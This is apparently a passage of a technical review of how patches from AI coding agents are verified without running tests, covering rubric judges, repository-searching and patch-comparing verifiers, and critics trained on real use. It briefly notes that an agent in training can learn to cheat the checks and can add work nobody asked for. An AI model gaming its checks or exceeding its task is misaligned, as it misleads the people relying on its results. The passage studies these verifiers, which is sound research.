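GPT-5 labelled 54 percent of the failed criteria useful. Raghavendra and colleagues report that the most common useful ones concerned a root cause that the patch had missed (17.5 percent) or an edge case that it did not handle (15.1 percent). Many of the criteria not labelled useful required one particular fix, repeated another criterion or made wrong assumptions about tests, such as expecting the patch to add some. When the rubric and the tests agreed about a patch, GPT-5 labelled 78 percent of the criteria useful.

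The audit is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. GPT-5 had also judged that the patches failed these criteria, so it was partly reviewing its own work, and the paper reports no human check of the labels. The labels also apply to individual criteria, and a rejected patch can fail three pointless criteria and one that exposes a real bug, so the audit does not give the share of rejected patches that are wrong. Some of the "useful" labels cover unrelated edits, which can make a patch harder to maintain without making it incorrect. The audit supports the claim that many of the objections have some substance, but not the broader conclusion in Raghavendra and colleagues' summary that rubrics which disagree with the tests are "often right".

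The scores of human-written reference patches also indicate how many criteria are unnecessary. When Raghavendra and colleagues graded these patches, the average score was 0.87 under rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, 0.84 under those by GPT-5, 0.82 under those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.67 under those by Qwen3-32B. Some of the lost points may reflect real flaws in the patches or mistakes by the judge, but the patches tend to lose the most points on the file-change axis, as they would if the rubrics were too specific about where to make a change.

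A strict threshold would therefore reject many good patches. Gerek and colleagues graded all 500 reference patches with rubrics written by the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average score was 0.81 and the median 0.88, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject more than half of these accepted fixes. Only 11.8 percent met every criterion. Long rubrics make perfect scores especially rare. If a correct patch has a 97 percent chance of meeting each of 22 criteria, and the chances are independent, it has only a 51 percent chance of meeting them all. Even at the audit's threshold of 0.7, up to a quarter of the reference patches would fail.

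### Can better instructions prevent this?

Gerek and colleagues tried to prevent criteria that only one fix can meet. They told the rubric writer that any correct implementation must be able to satisfy every criterion, and that a criterion about new tests or changelog entries must have the lowest weight. They refined these instructions with an automatic search on 185 tasks, which rewarded rubrics for giving passing patches a perfect score and failing patches a lower one. The search used test verdicts on 809 patches, so this version needs tests during development but not in use.

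The reference patches' average score was no higher than under Claude Sonnet 4.5's original rubrics, although the judge and the length of the rubrics also changed. Gerek and colleagues also divided the passing patches by how much of the reference patch's code structure they shared, ignoring variable names. Similar patches still scored higher, averaging 0.872 compared with 0.777 for different ones, and the gap was largest on the file-change axis.

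The writer was not given the reference patch's content, but it may have memorized the fix during training, since every task was public by then, or inferred the most obvious place for a fix from the code. The rubrics still measured more than similarity to the reference patch. When Gerek and colleagues compared the failing patches with only those passing patches that were written differently from the reference, the AUC within tasks was 0.763, against 0.872 for the passing patches that were similar to it.

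Developers could also revise each generated rubric before it is used. Shi and colleagues (2025), discussed by Gerek and colleagues, had developers do this before people and a model graded patches with the rubric. The model agreed less with the human graders when it used the unrevised version. Nobody has yet measured how much this would improve Agentic Rubrics, and it would add human work to every issue.

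### Consistency and cost

A judge usually gives a criterion the same mark when it grades the same patch again. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. The marks varied on 2 percent of Claude's criteria and 9 percent of Qwen's, which suggests that stronger models write clearer criteria. In a larger check with GPT-5.4, Gerek and colleagues found that the marks varied on 4.8 percent of criteria. Giving the judge more time to reason raised the share to 6.9 percent and used about ten times as many output tokens.

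Writing a new rubric changes the scores much more than regrading with the same one. Gerek and colleagues had the same model write three rubrics for each of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of a patch's score was 0.081 between rubrics, about four times the 0.020 between repeated gradings with one rubric. The ranking of a task's four patches stayed the same across repeated gradings on 63 tasks, but it stayed the same between any two rubrics on only 33 to 37. Developers should therefore pay for more rubrics before more gradings. If the rubrics' errors are independent, averaging over three rubrics would reduce the standard deviation from 0.081 to about 0.047.

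Rubrics are cheap enough to write for thousands of issues. In the first version, Raghavendra and colleagues spent about $0.245 per task to write a rubric and $0.003 to grade each patch, so choosing among 16 patches cost $0.29. Choosing with generated tests cost $0.52, and choosing by similarity to a generated fix cost $0.74. Gerek and colleagues report a similar median of $0.25 per rubric and about half a cent per grading. Their rubric price includes the provider's discount for text that the model has already processed, and without it a rubric would cost about $1.16. Song and colleagues used about 13,000 containers in training, and rubrics for that many issues would cost about $3,250 at $0.25 each.

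The original rubric writer worked inside the benchmark's ready-made containers, so its results did not show that the method works without them. Gerek and colleagues' rubric writer needed only a fresh copy of the repository, with no environment for building or running the project.

### Ranking patches for the same task

The pooled AUC of 0.886 doesn't show how well rubrics rank patches for the same task, which Gerek and colleagues measured directly. They graded 7,291 patches from 15 systems submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between June 2024 and December 2025. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, the average AUC within tasks was 0.826 (95 percent interval 0.805 to 0.847). Leaving out the tasks used in the search for better instructions raised the average to 0.838. The rubrics ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 27 percent of tasks, but did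 no better than chance on 9 percent.

This is good evidence that rubric scores reflect more than how easy a task is. It is less clear how much the rubric adds to the judge's own ability, because Gerek and colleagues did not have GPT-5.4 score the same patches without a rubric. Each task's patches also came from different systems, which may make them easier to rank than several attempts by one agent.

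Three of the axes are about equally useful on their own. The AUC within tasks is 0.773 for file change, 0.766 for fit with the issue and 0.760 for runtime. Integrity reaches only 0.583, because a patch can leave tests and dependencies alone without fixing anything. The integrity criteria may be more useful in training, where an agent can learn to cheat.

### Mistakes that the judge makes

Some of the worst errors in Gerek and colleagues' data come from the judge. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, a patch made the requested change but left a stray line, `**kwargs):`, in another method. Python cannot load the file, so every test fails. The patch still scored 0.943. No criterion checked whether the code was valid Python, and the judge marked every integrity and runtime criterion as met, although the stray line is visible in the patch. A syntax check would have caught the error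 with almost no compute and without installing the project's dependencies.

The judge can also give identical changes very different scores. Resolving one Django issue required changing a single line to set a new default value for the permissions of uploaded files. Four systems submitted only that change. The judge gave three of the patches a score of 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

The difference comes from four criteria about what happens to uploaded files under the new setting. The code that applies the setting is in another file that the judge cannot see, so its marks on these criteria were probably guesses. The judge marked the four criteria either all met or all unmet on each of twelve patches with the same effective change. These criteria carry 11 of the rubric's 21 points, so one misreading removed more than half of a patch's possible score. Because errors cluster like this, a long rubric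 gives less protection against a misreading than its length suggests. The clustering may occur because the judge marks all the criteria in a single response.

These cases also show that repeated gradings can agree and still be wrong. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that little research has examined how reliably judges mark rubric criteria, and that long, complex agent outputs make marking harder. Neither Raghavendra and colleagues nor Gerek and colleagues compared individual marks with human experts' judgments, so the judge's error rate on patches is unknown.

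### Patches from stronger agents

The rubric scores of passing and failing patches move closer together as agents improve. Gerek and colleagues studied 15 systems. For the weakest, which resolves 25.2 percent of tasks, passing patches score 0.480 higher on average than failing ones. For the strongest, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 that resolves 79.2 percent, the gap is 0.062. The gap narrows almost entirely because failing patches from systems with higher resolve rates get higher scores.

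This may be partly because a strong agent's failing patches are closer to correct. Among the weakest system's failing patches, 3.8 percent pass at least some of the tests for the bug, compared with 29.8 percent for the strongest. But even among patches that pass none of those tests, agents with higher resolve rates get higher average scores, and the test results cannot confirm that their patches are better.

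Faulty tests probably contribute too, since Aggarwal and Hu found that strong agents fail mostly on tasks with narrow tests. The rubric was a better guide than the test verdict on one Django task, where a date field crashed when a user entered an enormous year. Thirteen of the 15 systems fixed the crash by extending the existing error handling, and nine of their patches scored 1.0 on the rubric. All of them failed because the hidden test requires the exact value `0-0-0`, which the issue never mentions. The reference patch, which returns that value, scored 0.77.

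A less favourable explanation is that strong agents make subtler mistakes, which neither the criteria nor a judge limited to the patch can detect. Gerek and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations. They had only one patch per task from each system, so they could not test how well rubrics choose among several attempts by the same strong agent. Raghavendra and colleagues' selection results come from two much weaker models, so a developer using a current agent should not expect gains of the same size.

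## Verifiers that read the repository, compare patches or simulate the tests

A rubric judge that sees only the patch has to guess how the change affects code in other files. Three other verifiers use more evidence but still don't run any code. Dockerless searches the repository. R4P, trained by Xu and colleagues, compares several patches for the same issue. The reward model in *SWE-World* reads the hidden tests and predicts their results. Developers can use each method only where they have the material it needs to score an attempt.

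| Verifier | Reference patch | Test code | Repository | Other patches for the issue | Works on an open bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Needed | – | Needed | – | No |
| R4P | – | – | – | Ideally three | Yes |
| SWE-World | Needed | Needed | – | – | No |

SWE-World needs the most because it also requires a fix that came with tests, and most of the fixes that Xu and colleagues counted had none. All three verifiers were trained on patches that the researchers had tested in containers.

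### Searching the repository for evidence

Dockerless starts with two to four questions about the issue and the reference patch. For the Django username bug, one question might be which classes contain the faulty pattern, and another might be which forms depend on those classes. Sub-agents search the repository with commands such as `find` and `grep`, and each returns a short answer with file names and line numbers. A judge then reads the issue, the candidate and reference patches, and the answers, and outputs 1 or 0. The score is calculated from the probabilities of the two digits, as it is from those of YES and NO in a classifier.

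In the prompts that Zeng and colleagues published for Dockerless, the judge receives the agent's patch but the question writer and the sub-agents do not. The search therefore covers the bug and the reference fix, and the judge cannot open a file to check anything unusual in the agent's patch. If that patch calls a function that the reference patch never touches, the sub-agents have no particular reason to look it up. The rubric writer used by Raghavendra and colleagues also explores the repository without seeing the patches.

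To train Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues had GLM-5, a large general-purpose model, carry out the whole procedure on patches they had already tested. They kept an investigation only if its verdict matched the test result, and dropped those in which a sub-agent took fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns. They also allowed at most four failing examples for each passing one. They then fine-tuned a single 9-billion-parameter model to write the questions, investigate them and give the verdict.

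This filter keeps some bad reasoning, because a verdict has only two possible values and a guess can match the tests by chance. Suppose GLM-5 finds decisive evidence on 60 of every 100 patches and guesses on the other 40. If half of the guesses match the tests, the filter keeps 80 investigations, 20 of which are guesses. The filter also drops good reasoning when the tests are wrong, such as an investigation that finds a defect in a patch that weak tests passed.

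Zeng and colleagues compared Dockerless with general-purpose judges and trained classifiers on 500 attempts from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages.

| Verifier | Had the reference patch | AUC, Verified | AUC, Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Yes | 0.810 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 0.732 | 0.625 |
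| Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| DeepSWE classifier | Not stated | 0.667 | 0.629 |

The general-purpose judges also had the reference patch, so the patch does not explain Dockerless's lead over them. They lacked repository access, special training and a way to give a graded score. The comparison with the DeepSWE classifier is less even, because classifiers of this type normally read the agent's trajectory without a reference patch, and the paper does not mention providing one. Part of the 14-point lead on Verified may come from having the reference patch.

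On the second set, the lead is 12.6 points over GPT-5.4 and 8.2 points over Kimi-K2.5, the stronger of those two models on this set. Each of these AUCs has a margin of error of roughly 6 points because there were so few attempts.

### How much the search adds

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of questions on the Verified attempts. The AUC was 0.783 with no questions (and therefore no search), 0.810 with four, 0.796 with six and 0.803 with eight. They suggest that extra questions bring in redundant or noisy evidence, although differences this small could also be due to chance.

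Without asking any questions, a 9-billion-parameter model that reads only the issue and the two patches does better than GPT-5.4 with the same inputs. Without search, Dockerless keeps about half of its lead over GPT-5.4 and 11.6 points of its 14.3-point lead over the DeepSWE classifier. Search may contribute less than the other 2.7 points, because Zeng and colleagues trained the judge on examples that came with answers, and it might do better without answers if they had trained it that way. Search could matter more in unfamiliar repositories, since the Verified tasks come from famous Python projects that models know well. The experiment did not cover the other languages.

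In one Matplotlib task, Dockerless gave a high score to a correct patch written differently from the reference. The reference patch stores the colour of an axis label in a helper variable, while the agent's patch puts the same condition directly in the call and passes the tests. The DeepSWE classifier gave the agent's patch 0.035, and a measure of text similarity to the reference gave it 0.468. Dockerless's sub-agents found that the fix has to cover both the x-axis and the y-axis, and its judge gave the patch 0.996. This is a single chosen example, and Zeng and colleagues do not report the AUC separately for correct patches that look unlike the reference, which would show how much the verifier's scores depend on resemblance to the reference.

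In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) also found that access to the repository helps little by itself, but they found a way to make it more useful. They gave Claude models the reference patch, the hidden tests and the repository, but did not let them run the project. The models had to decide whether each of 200 patches, half of them correct, would get the same test results as the reference patch.

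| How the model worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the issue and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full edited files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free exploration of the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with a required template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The template requires the model to write down what each patch changes, then trace every test through both versions of the code. An answer that the patches differ must include a test that would give different results. The template roughly doubled the number of steps, from 20 to 38 for Opus 4.5, and removed almost half of the errors.

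A Django task shows why the tracing helps. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. One of them calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which in ordinary Python turns the year 476 into "76". Without the template, the model concluded that both patches work. With it, the model looked up `format` and found that the Django file defines its own function of that name, which expects a date and crashes when given a number. A judge that sees only the patch cannot know this. Dockerless might also catch more such errors if its sub-agents traced the agent's patch, but Zeng and colleagues did not try this.

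Searching also takes time. When Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless in training, it needed about three minutes per patch, longer than the tests took. It saves the work of building containers but doesn't shorten scoring. The delay hardly mattered in that training because the agent took 38 minutes per attempt on average.

### Judging four patches together

The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes verifiers that score each patch separately from those that compare patches. Separate scoring takes little compute, but a score has to mean the same thing for every patch. Comparing patches avoids this requirement but takes more calls to the verifier. R4P combines the two approaches. It takes the issue and four patches in one prompt, generates reasoning about them, and lists those it classifies as correct, which can be all or none.

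Xu and colleagues trained R4P by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Its reward is the share of the four patches that it judges correctly:

r = (1/4) Σ 1(verdict on patch i = test verdict on patch i).

An answer in the wrong format gets 0. With a single patch, a guess earns the full reward half the time, so bad reasoning often gets as much credit as good reasoning. With four patches, a guess still earns 0.5 on average, but the chance of a full reward falls to one in 16 and the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Xu and colleagues found that training on single patches was unstable and at best barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

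R4P judged 72.2 percent of patches correctly in a test of 335 groups of four, with one patch from each of four agents. Before training, the same model got 55.9 percent when it judged patches one at a time and 61.9 percent when it saw four together, so comparing patches helped even without training. R4P's accuracy was close to that of GPT-5 (76.2 percent), Gemini 3.1 Pro (73.8 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (71.6 percent), which were given the same four-patch prompt.

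Xu and colleagues think comparing patches helps mainly because models are too generous with a patch when they see it alone. Other patches reveal what it left out, or show code from a part of the repository that it doesn't touch.

A Django issue shows how the comparison can still fail. Django passes each web request through a chain of components called middleware. Before creating a component, Django adapts the handler, the function the component will call next, to the right mode. If the component then opts out, the adapted handler stays in place and breaks the chain. Two of the four patches solve this by keeping the adapted handler in a temporary variable until the component is in use. The other two create the component before adapting the handler, which doesn't work.

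R4P accepted both correct patches and one of the two incorrect ones. Its explanation described the incorrect patch it accepted as adapting the handler before passing it on, but the code does the reverse. The explanation made the same error about the other incorrect patch, which R4P rejected only because the patch lacked an `else` block. The reward formula gives this answer 0.75, which includes credit for that rejection even though the reasoning behind it was faulty.

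Claude Sonnet 4 made a different mistake on the same group. It judged that both correct patches would work but listed only the one it rated as cleaner, as if the task were to choose only one.

### Why R4P gets whole groups right

R4P judged all four patches correctly in 41.8 percent of groups. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every patch, its accuracy of 72.2 percent per patch would make that figure 27 percent (0.722⁴).

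One reason for the difference is that some groups are easier than others. R4P's accuracy approaches 90 percent when the four patches are either very similar or very different. If it were 90 percent in half of the groups and 54 percent in the rest, the average would still be 72 percent, but R4P would judge all four patches correctly in 66 percent of the easy groups and 9 percent of the hard ones, or 37 percent overall. Another reason is that verdicts within a group are correlated. A wrong interpretation of the issue will probably lead to several wrong verdicts, and judging two patches that make the same change is almost a single decision.

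This clustering also lowers R4P's accuracy in the groups where it made at least one mistake. It judged 52 percent of the patches in those groups correctly, compared with the 62 percent expected if its errors were independent.

Xu and colleagues define the 41.8 percent as the share of groups in which R4P picked exactly the right set of patches, but their printed formula checks only whether it picked the right number. Under that formula, a group in which R4P accepted one bad patch and rejected one good one would count as a match. In a group with two correct patches, independent errors would produce a match 44 percent of the time. If Xu and colleagues calculated the figure this way, R4P's errors may not be clustered.

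### What R4P can select

When Xu and colleagues gave R4P one correct and one incorrect patch for the same issue, it chose the correct one 69.8 percent of the time. This is effectively a within-task AUC of about 0.70, although R4P was not trained to judge pairs.

R4P also chose among 16 patches by Mini-SE, an agent trained with R4P's verdicts as the reward. It first discarded the patches it judged incorrect and then, from the rest, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised the resolve rate from 26.2 to 32.8 percent. Without reading the trajectories, R4P also selected among the DeepSWE agent's attempts about as well as DeepSWE's own classifier.

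Short patches give R4P little information, and its accuracy tends to rise with the number of edited lines. Xu and colleagues advise against using it on extremely short patches, which would exclude many one-line fixes. If a developer has fewer than four patches, R4P fills the group with empty ones, so a lone patch is compared only with empty patches.

Comparing patches may also help less when they all come from the same agent, as they do in training, because they are more likely to share a mistake. Using patches from different agents does not guarantee good selection, since the gain over random choice was small in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*.

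### Predicting the test results

SWE-World's reward model replaces the program that runs the tests. Its prompt contains the issue, the agent's patch, the reference patch, the code of the hidden tests, and a short analysis of the bug that GLM-4.6 wrote with access to the reference patch and the tests. The reward model works through the code, writes a report of which tests would pass and which would fail, and gives a verdict of 1 only if all of them would pass.

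To train it, the researchers collected 21,000 attempts with real test results, half of which passed. They showed each result to a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and had it write reasoning that led to that result without mentioning that it knew the answer. Another model removed reasoning that gave the answer away. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to produce the reasoning, the report and the verdict. In a trial with 4,000 examples, including the reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8 to 71.2 percent.

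The trained models judge 75.4 and 77.0 percent of attempts correctly. The published precision and recall imply that about 55 percent of attempts pass, so accepting every attempt would score about 55 percent. GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 76.8 percent. The 32-billion-parameter model accepts 77 percent of passing attempts and about 27 percent of failing ones, which for a yes-or-no judge corresponds to an AUC of 0.75. SWE-RM, the classifier by Shum and colleagues, has a slightly higher AUC without seeing the tests or the reference patch. The two AUCs come from different sets of attempts, but 0.75 is a modest result for a model that can read the tests.

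The number of tests is part of the difficulty. Issues in SWE-World's own dataset have on average about 2 fail-to-pass tests and 42 pass-to-pass tests, and a single predicted failure rejects a patch. A model that predicted each of 44 results correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole report right for only 64 percent of patches. The researchers measured the accuracy of the final verdict but not of the individual lines in the report, so when the model predicts a failure, a developer cannot assume that it has identified the right test.

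The model selects patches better than one might expect from its accuracy. The researchers scored each of eight attempts three times and submitted the one with the highest average. This raised the resolve rate from 55.0 to 68.2 percent, well above what the two older classifiers achieved on the same attempts. Scoring each attempt three times may have added little, because the paper reports a temperature of 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical.

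Song and colleagues used the same method for SWE-Master. Before reinforcement learning, their agent resolved 57.8 percent of tasks with one attempt and 70.2 percent when SWE-World chose among eight. After reinforcement learning, the final agent resolved 70.8 percent with the same method, so selection removed most of the later agent's advantage. The text of their paper gives SWE-World's accuracy as 77.6 percent and its precision as 71.6 percent, but a table reverses the two numbers. The table is probably right, which would make the accuracy on these attempts about 72 percent. Its figures imply that 58 percent of the attempts pass, which fits the agent, while those in the text imply 39 percent.

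SWE-World chooses a patch by reading the tests that will grade it and the human-written fix. Neither exists for an open issue, so these selection results do not show what a developer could achieve on a new bug. The classifiers it outperformed did not have this information. SWE-World is more useful for training on past issues whose tests exist but whose containers do not build. The researchers gathered 16,550 issues from 3,763 repositories without building containers for them.

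### Errors that are hard to see in the code

Models that read code tend to predict that it works. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, took tests from SWE-bench Verified that fail before the fix and pass after it, and asked 12 models to predict the results. Each model received the test and all the project code that the test would run, so it did not need to search for the relevant code. GPT-5.5 caught 73.5 percent of the failures, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 34.5 percent and GPT-5.4 caught 23.5 percent. When GPT-5.4 predicted a failure, it was right 96 percent of the time. Bogomolov and Zharov think the models rely on names and comments instead of on what the code does.

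This task is in some ways harder than judging a patch, because the models had no issue description or reference patch and had to estimate running time and memory use in the same answer. But Xu and colleagues found the same bias in models that judge a patch alone, and it is dangerous in a verifier, which has to catch failures.

Ugare and Chandra looked at the errors that Opus 4.5 still made with their template. Some came from assuming what a function does without tracing it. Others came from finding a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluding that no test would detect it. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes.

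The remaining errors came from outside libraries, whose source code the model could not read, so it guessed their behaviour from function names. A more capable model would have the same problem unless it had memorised the library, because a bare copy of a repository does not include its dependencies. A developer could download the right version of each library for the verifier to read, but finding those versions is part of the work of building a container.

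A compiler reports mismatched types and linking errors at once, while someone reading the code has to work them out. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the lack of compiler messages explains why the agents they trained without containers did worse in Rust and C.

Running time is also hard to judge by reading code. Xu and colleagues report that patches written by language models often contain slow algorithms or endless loops. When they ran the tests during Mini-SE's training, 29 of 49 validation tasks hit the 30-minute limit. In Bogomolov and Zharov's experiment, even the best model's estimates of running time were off by a factor of almost four on average. A verifier that makes such errors will accept some patches that would time out in a real test run.

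## Scoring how the agent worked as well as what it produced

Two agents can submit the same patch after working very differently. One might reproduce the bug, find the cause and check the fix, while the other repeats a failing command ten times and then guesses correctly. Both get the same result from tests and from any verifier that reads only the patch. Some developers therefore write rubrics for how the agent works. They hope to train better agents on well-conducted attempts, and to use signs of good or bad conduct to judge attempts where there are no tests.

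### Choosing each step with a rubric

Developers often fine-tune an agent on its own attempts, keeping only those that pass the tests. This keeps any bad habits that did not prevent a pass and discards careful attempts that failed because of one small mistake. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, ETH Zurich and ByteDance, 2026) adds a judge to this process. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and the judge picks one to carry out. The tests still run at the end, and only passing attempts go into the training data.

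The judge is a general-purpose ByteDance model. It receives the issue, the history of the attempt and the reference patch, and gives each proposed action 0 to 4 points on four equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Workflow | The action completes a missing step in a fixed sequence: run the existing tests, inspect the relevant files, reproduce the bug, edit, run the tests again, test edge cases, summarize |
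| Information gain | The action is likely to reveal the cause or implement the fix |
| Strategic value | The action builds on earlier findings or rules out a dead end |
| Error control | The action avoids syntax errors, repeated failures and irrelevant work |

Suppose an agent working on the Django username bug has already found the file with the two validators. It might search for the file again (scoring 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.5), edit the first pattern (2, 2, 3 and 4, or 2.75), or write a script that submits a username ending in a line break (4, 4, 3 and 4, or 3.75). The judge would pick the script, because its instructions strongly favour running tests and reproducing the bug if the agent has done neither.

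In a second version, the agent continues for five or seven steps in three separate copies of the environment, and the judge compares the continuations in pairs. The judge sees the output of each command, whereas in the single-step version it sees only the proposed commands, because running every candidate would require several live environments at every step. Longer continuations also differ more from each other, which makes them easier to rank, but the agent can continue a bad habit for several steps before the judge intervenes.

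Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter agent on 500 trajectories collected in each way, and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 28.0% |
| Passing attempts, no rubric | 36.6% |
| Rubric, 3 candidate actions per step | 39.3% |
| Rubric, 5 candidate actions per step | 42.6% |
| Rubric, 3 candidate segments of 7 steps | 40.2% |
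| Rubric, 3 candidate segments of 5 steps | 40.5% |

The best version resolved 30 more tasks than the agent trained without the rubric, a lead of 6 percentage points. If the two agents had different outcomes on 120 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on that lead would be about 4 points, so the lead is probably more than chance variation in the test. The margin does not account for chance variation between training runs. The three versions with three candidates are too close to rank.

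Whether the rubric caused the gain is much less clear. The judge had the reference patch, so it could steer the agent toward the lines that needed to change. A judge with the patch and no criteria for how the agent worked might have done as well, but the study did not include one.

### What changed in the agent's behaviour

| Behaviour on the test tasks | Before | No rubric | Rubric, 5 candidates |
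|---|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 76.6% | 81.7% | 87.8% |
| Wrote tests | 74.6% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| Ran a reproduction script | 3.0% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Made an avoidable error | – | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Average number of steps | – | 35.2 | 32.0 |

The avoidable errors include opening a file that does not exist and trying to replace text that is not there. Huang and colleagues counted tests and scripts by searching the trajectories for keywords, so a useless test counts as much as a good one. Because the rubric also asked for these habits, the increases confirm that the agent picked up what the judge selected for, but they don't show that the habits helped it fix bugs.

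A rough calculation suggests that testing accounts for little of the gain. In data from Wang, Chen and colleagues, SWE-bench attempts with too little testing pass 21 percentage points less often than other attempts. The rubric raised the share of attempts that ran tests by 6.1 points. Even if testing caused the whole difference in pass rates, that increase would account for only about 1.3 points of the 6.0-point gain in resolve rate. Making fewer errors and reaching the right code sooner probably contributed more, and the reference patch would have helped the judge select for both.

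Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger agent, whose initial training included 500 trajectories by Claude Opus 4. It resolved 48.0 percent of tasks at the start, more than the 43 percent that the judge resolves when working as an agent. Fine-tuning on passing attempts lowered this to 46.8 percent, while adding the rubric, with three candidates per step, raised it to 50.6 percent. They conclude that a judge can be useful without being the better programmer. But the improvement over the starting point is only 13 tasks, and they attribute the drop of 1.2 points without the rubric to normal fluctuation. The judge was also given the answer, which makes up for a lot of weakness as a programmer.

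The stronger agent's behavior hardly changed. It ran reproduction scripts in 25.6 percent of attempts with the rubric and 23.4 percent without it, and took three fewer steps on average. Its error rate was slightly higher. It already ran tests in 96 percent of attempts before fine-tuning, so the rubric could do little to increase testing.

### Learning from real use

This method needs tests and a reference patch, and a developer asking an agent for help usually has neither. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a verifier, which they call a critic, on records of people using OpenHands, the open-source platform for coding agents that they work on. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each starting with a request from the user and ending when the agent reports that it has finished. An attempt at a benchmark task is one segment, but a real conversation may have many because users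 clarify requests, make corrections and change their minds.

OpenAI's o3 model labelled each segment with 24 features. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action at least three times, or adding things nobody asked for. Nine describe the user's reply, including whether the user corrected the agent or asked it to undo its work. The last two distinguish outside failures, such as a network fault, from failures the agent caused. o3 had access to the conversation but not to what later happened to the code.

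For some segments, Wang, Chen and colleagues could also trace the agent's commits (saved sets of changes) to a pull request and measure how much of the code was still there at the end:

survival = lines still in the final merged version / lines the segment added or changed.

If a segment adds 40 lines and later work replaces 10 of them, its survival is 0.75. Only 4 percent of segments have this measurement, because many produce no commit or none that can be traced with confidence. In the training set, 4,266 of 150,290 segments have it, or just under 3 percent.

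The critic learns from the other segments as well, because it predicts the features and the outcome together. Leaving out any weighting between the two parts, the loss on one segment is

L = Σ_j ℓ(f_j, f̂_j) + m · ℓ(y, ŷ),

where f_j is the label for feature j, f̂_j is the critic's prediction, y is the outcome and ŷ is its prediction. ℓ is the loss used for a pass-or-fail classifier, and m is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it isn't. In the version that selected patches best, y is 1 only if every line survived. A segment without an outcome still trains the model to notice a skipped test or a misread request, and the outcome prediction can draw on the same internal representation.

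The finished critic has 4 billion parameters and takes about a second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3. Its predictions of the agent and infrastructure features have an average AUC of 0.78, measured against o3's labels, which may be wrong.

### Merged requests and surviving code as targets

A simpler target is whether the project merged the pull request. This label is available for 6 percent of segments, but every segment in a pull request gets the same label, including one whose code the user later discarded.

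Merging also depends on things other than the quality of the work. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), projects merged 71.5 percent of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, with rates ranging from 43.0 percent for GitHub Copilot to 82.6 percent for OpenAI Codex. The median decision on a Codex request took less than an hour, which leaves little time for a careful review. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers the same number of requests, the merge rate was 84 percent for documentation changes, 64 percent for bug fixes and 55 percent for performance improvements. A critic could therefore predict merges fairly well from the agent or the type of task, without assessing the code.

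People also finish much of the work that agents start. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 pull requests opened by agents and found that only 54.1 percent consisted entirely of the agent's commits. If the rest are scored by whether they were merged, the agent gets credit for repairs that people made.

Survival deals with some of this, because code that a person replaces before the merge counts against the segment that produced it. But it still measures what people kept, so a bug in code that nobody runs survives, and good code disappears if the user chooses a different design. The critic's measure also stops at the merge, before most users have run the code.

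Studies that follow code after the merge disagree about how agents compare with people. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites one study in which human-written lines outlast every agent's, and another in which some agents' code changes less often than human code. Such studies may differ in whether they count lines, files or whole pull requests, how long they follow them, and how they identify who made a later change. A third study, described in *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that agents' code disappears at about the same rate as human code but needs more corrective maintenance, a difference in quality that survival rates alone would not have shown.

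Wang, Chen and colleagues prefer survival as a target, but their full results give mixed support for this. The table shows each critic's AUC on held-out real segments. It also shows the share of SWE-bench tasks each critic resolved by choosing among eight attempts, counting only tasks with both passing and failing attempts.

| Training target | AUC, real use | Best of 8, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
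| Benchmark tests only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge, with features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| All lines survive, with features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| At least half survive, with features | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Exact share surviving, with features | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a post announcing the critic, compares an AUC of 0.69 for predicting survival with 0.58 for predicting merging. Without the features, the AUCs are 0.65 and 0.64, so most of the gap comes from how the features interact with each target. The AUCs also measure different things, because each critic trained on real use predicts the outcome it was trained on.

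Although the critic is meant for real use, adding the features raised the real-use AUC in only one version and lowered it in the other three. Their benefit is much clearer in selection on SWE-bench, where three of the four versions with features did far better than those without.

### Do benchmark lessons carry over?

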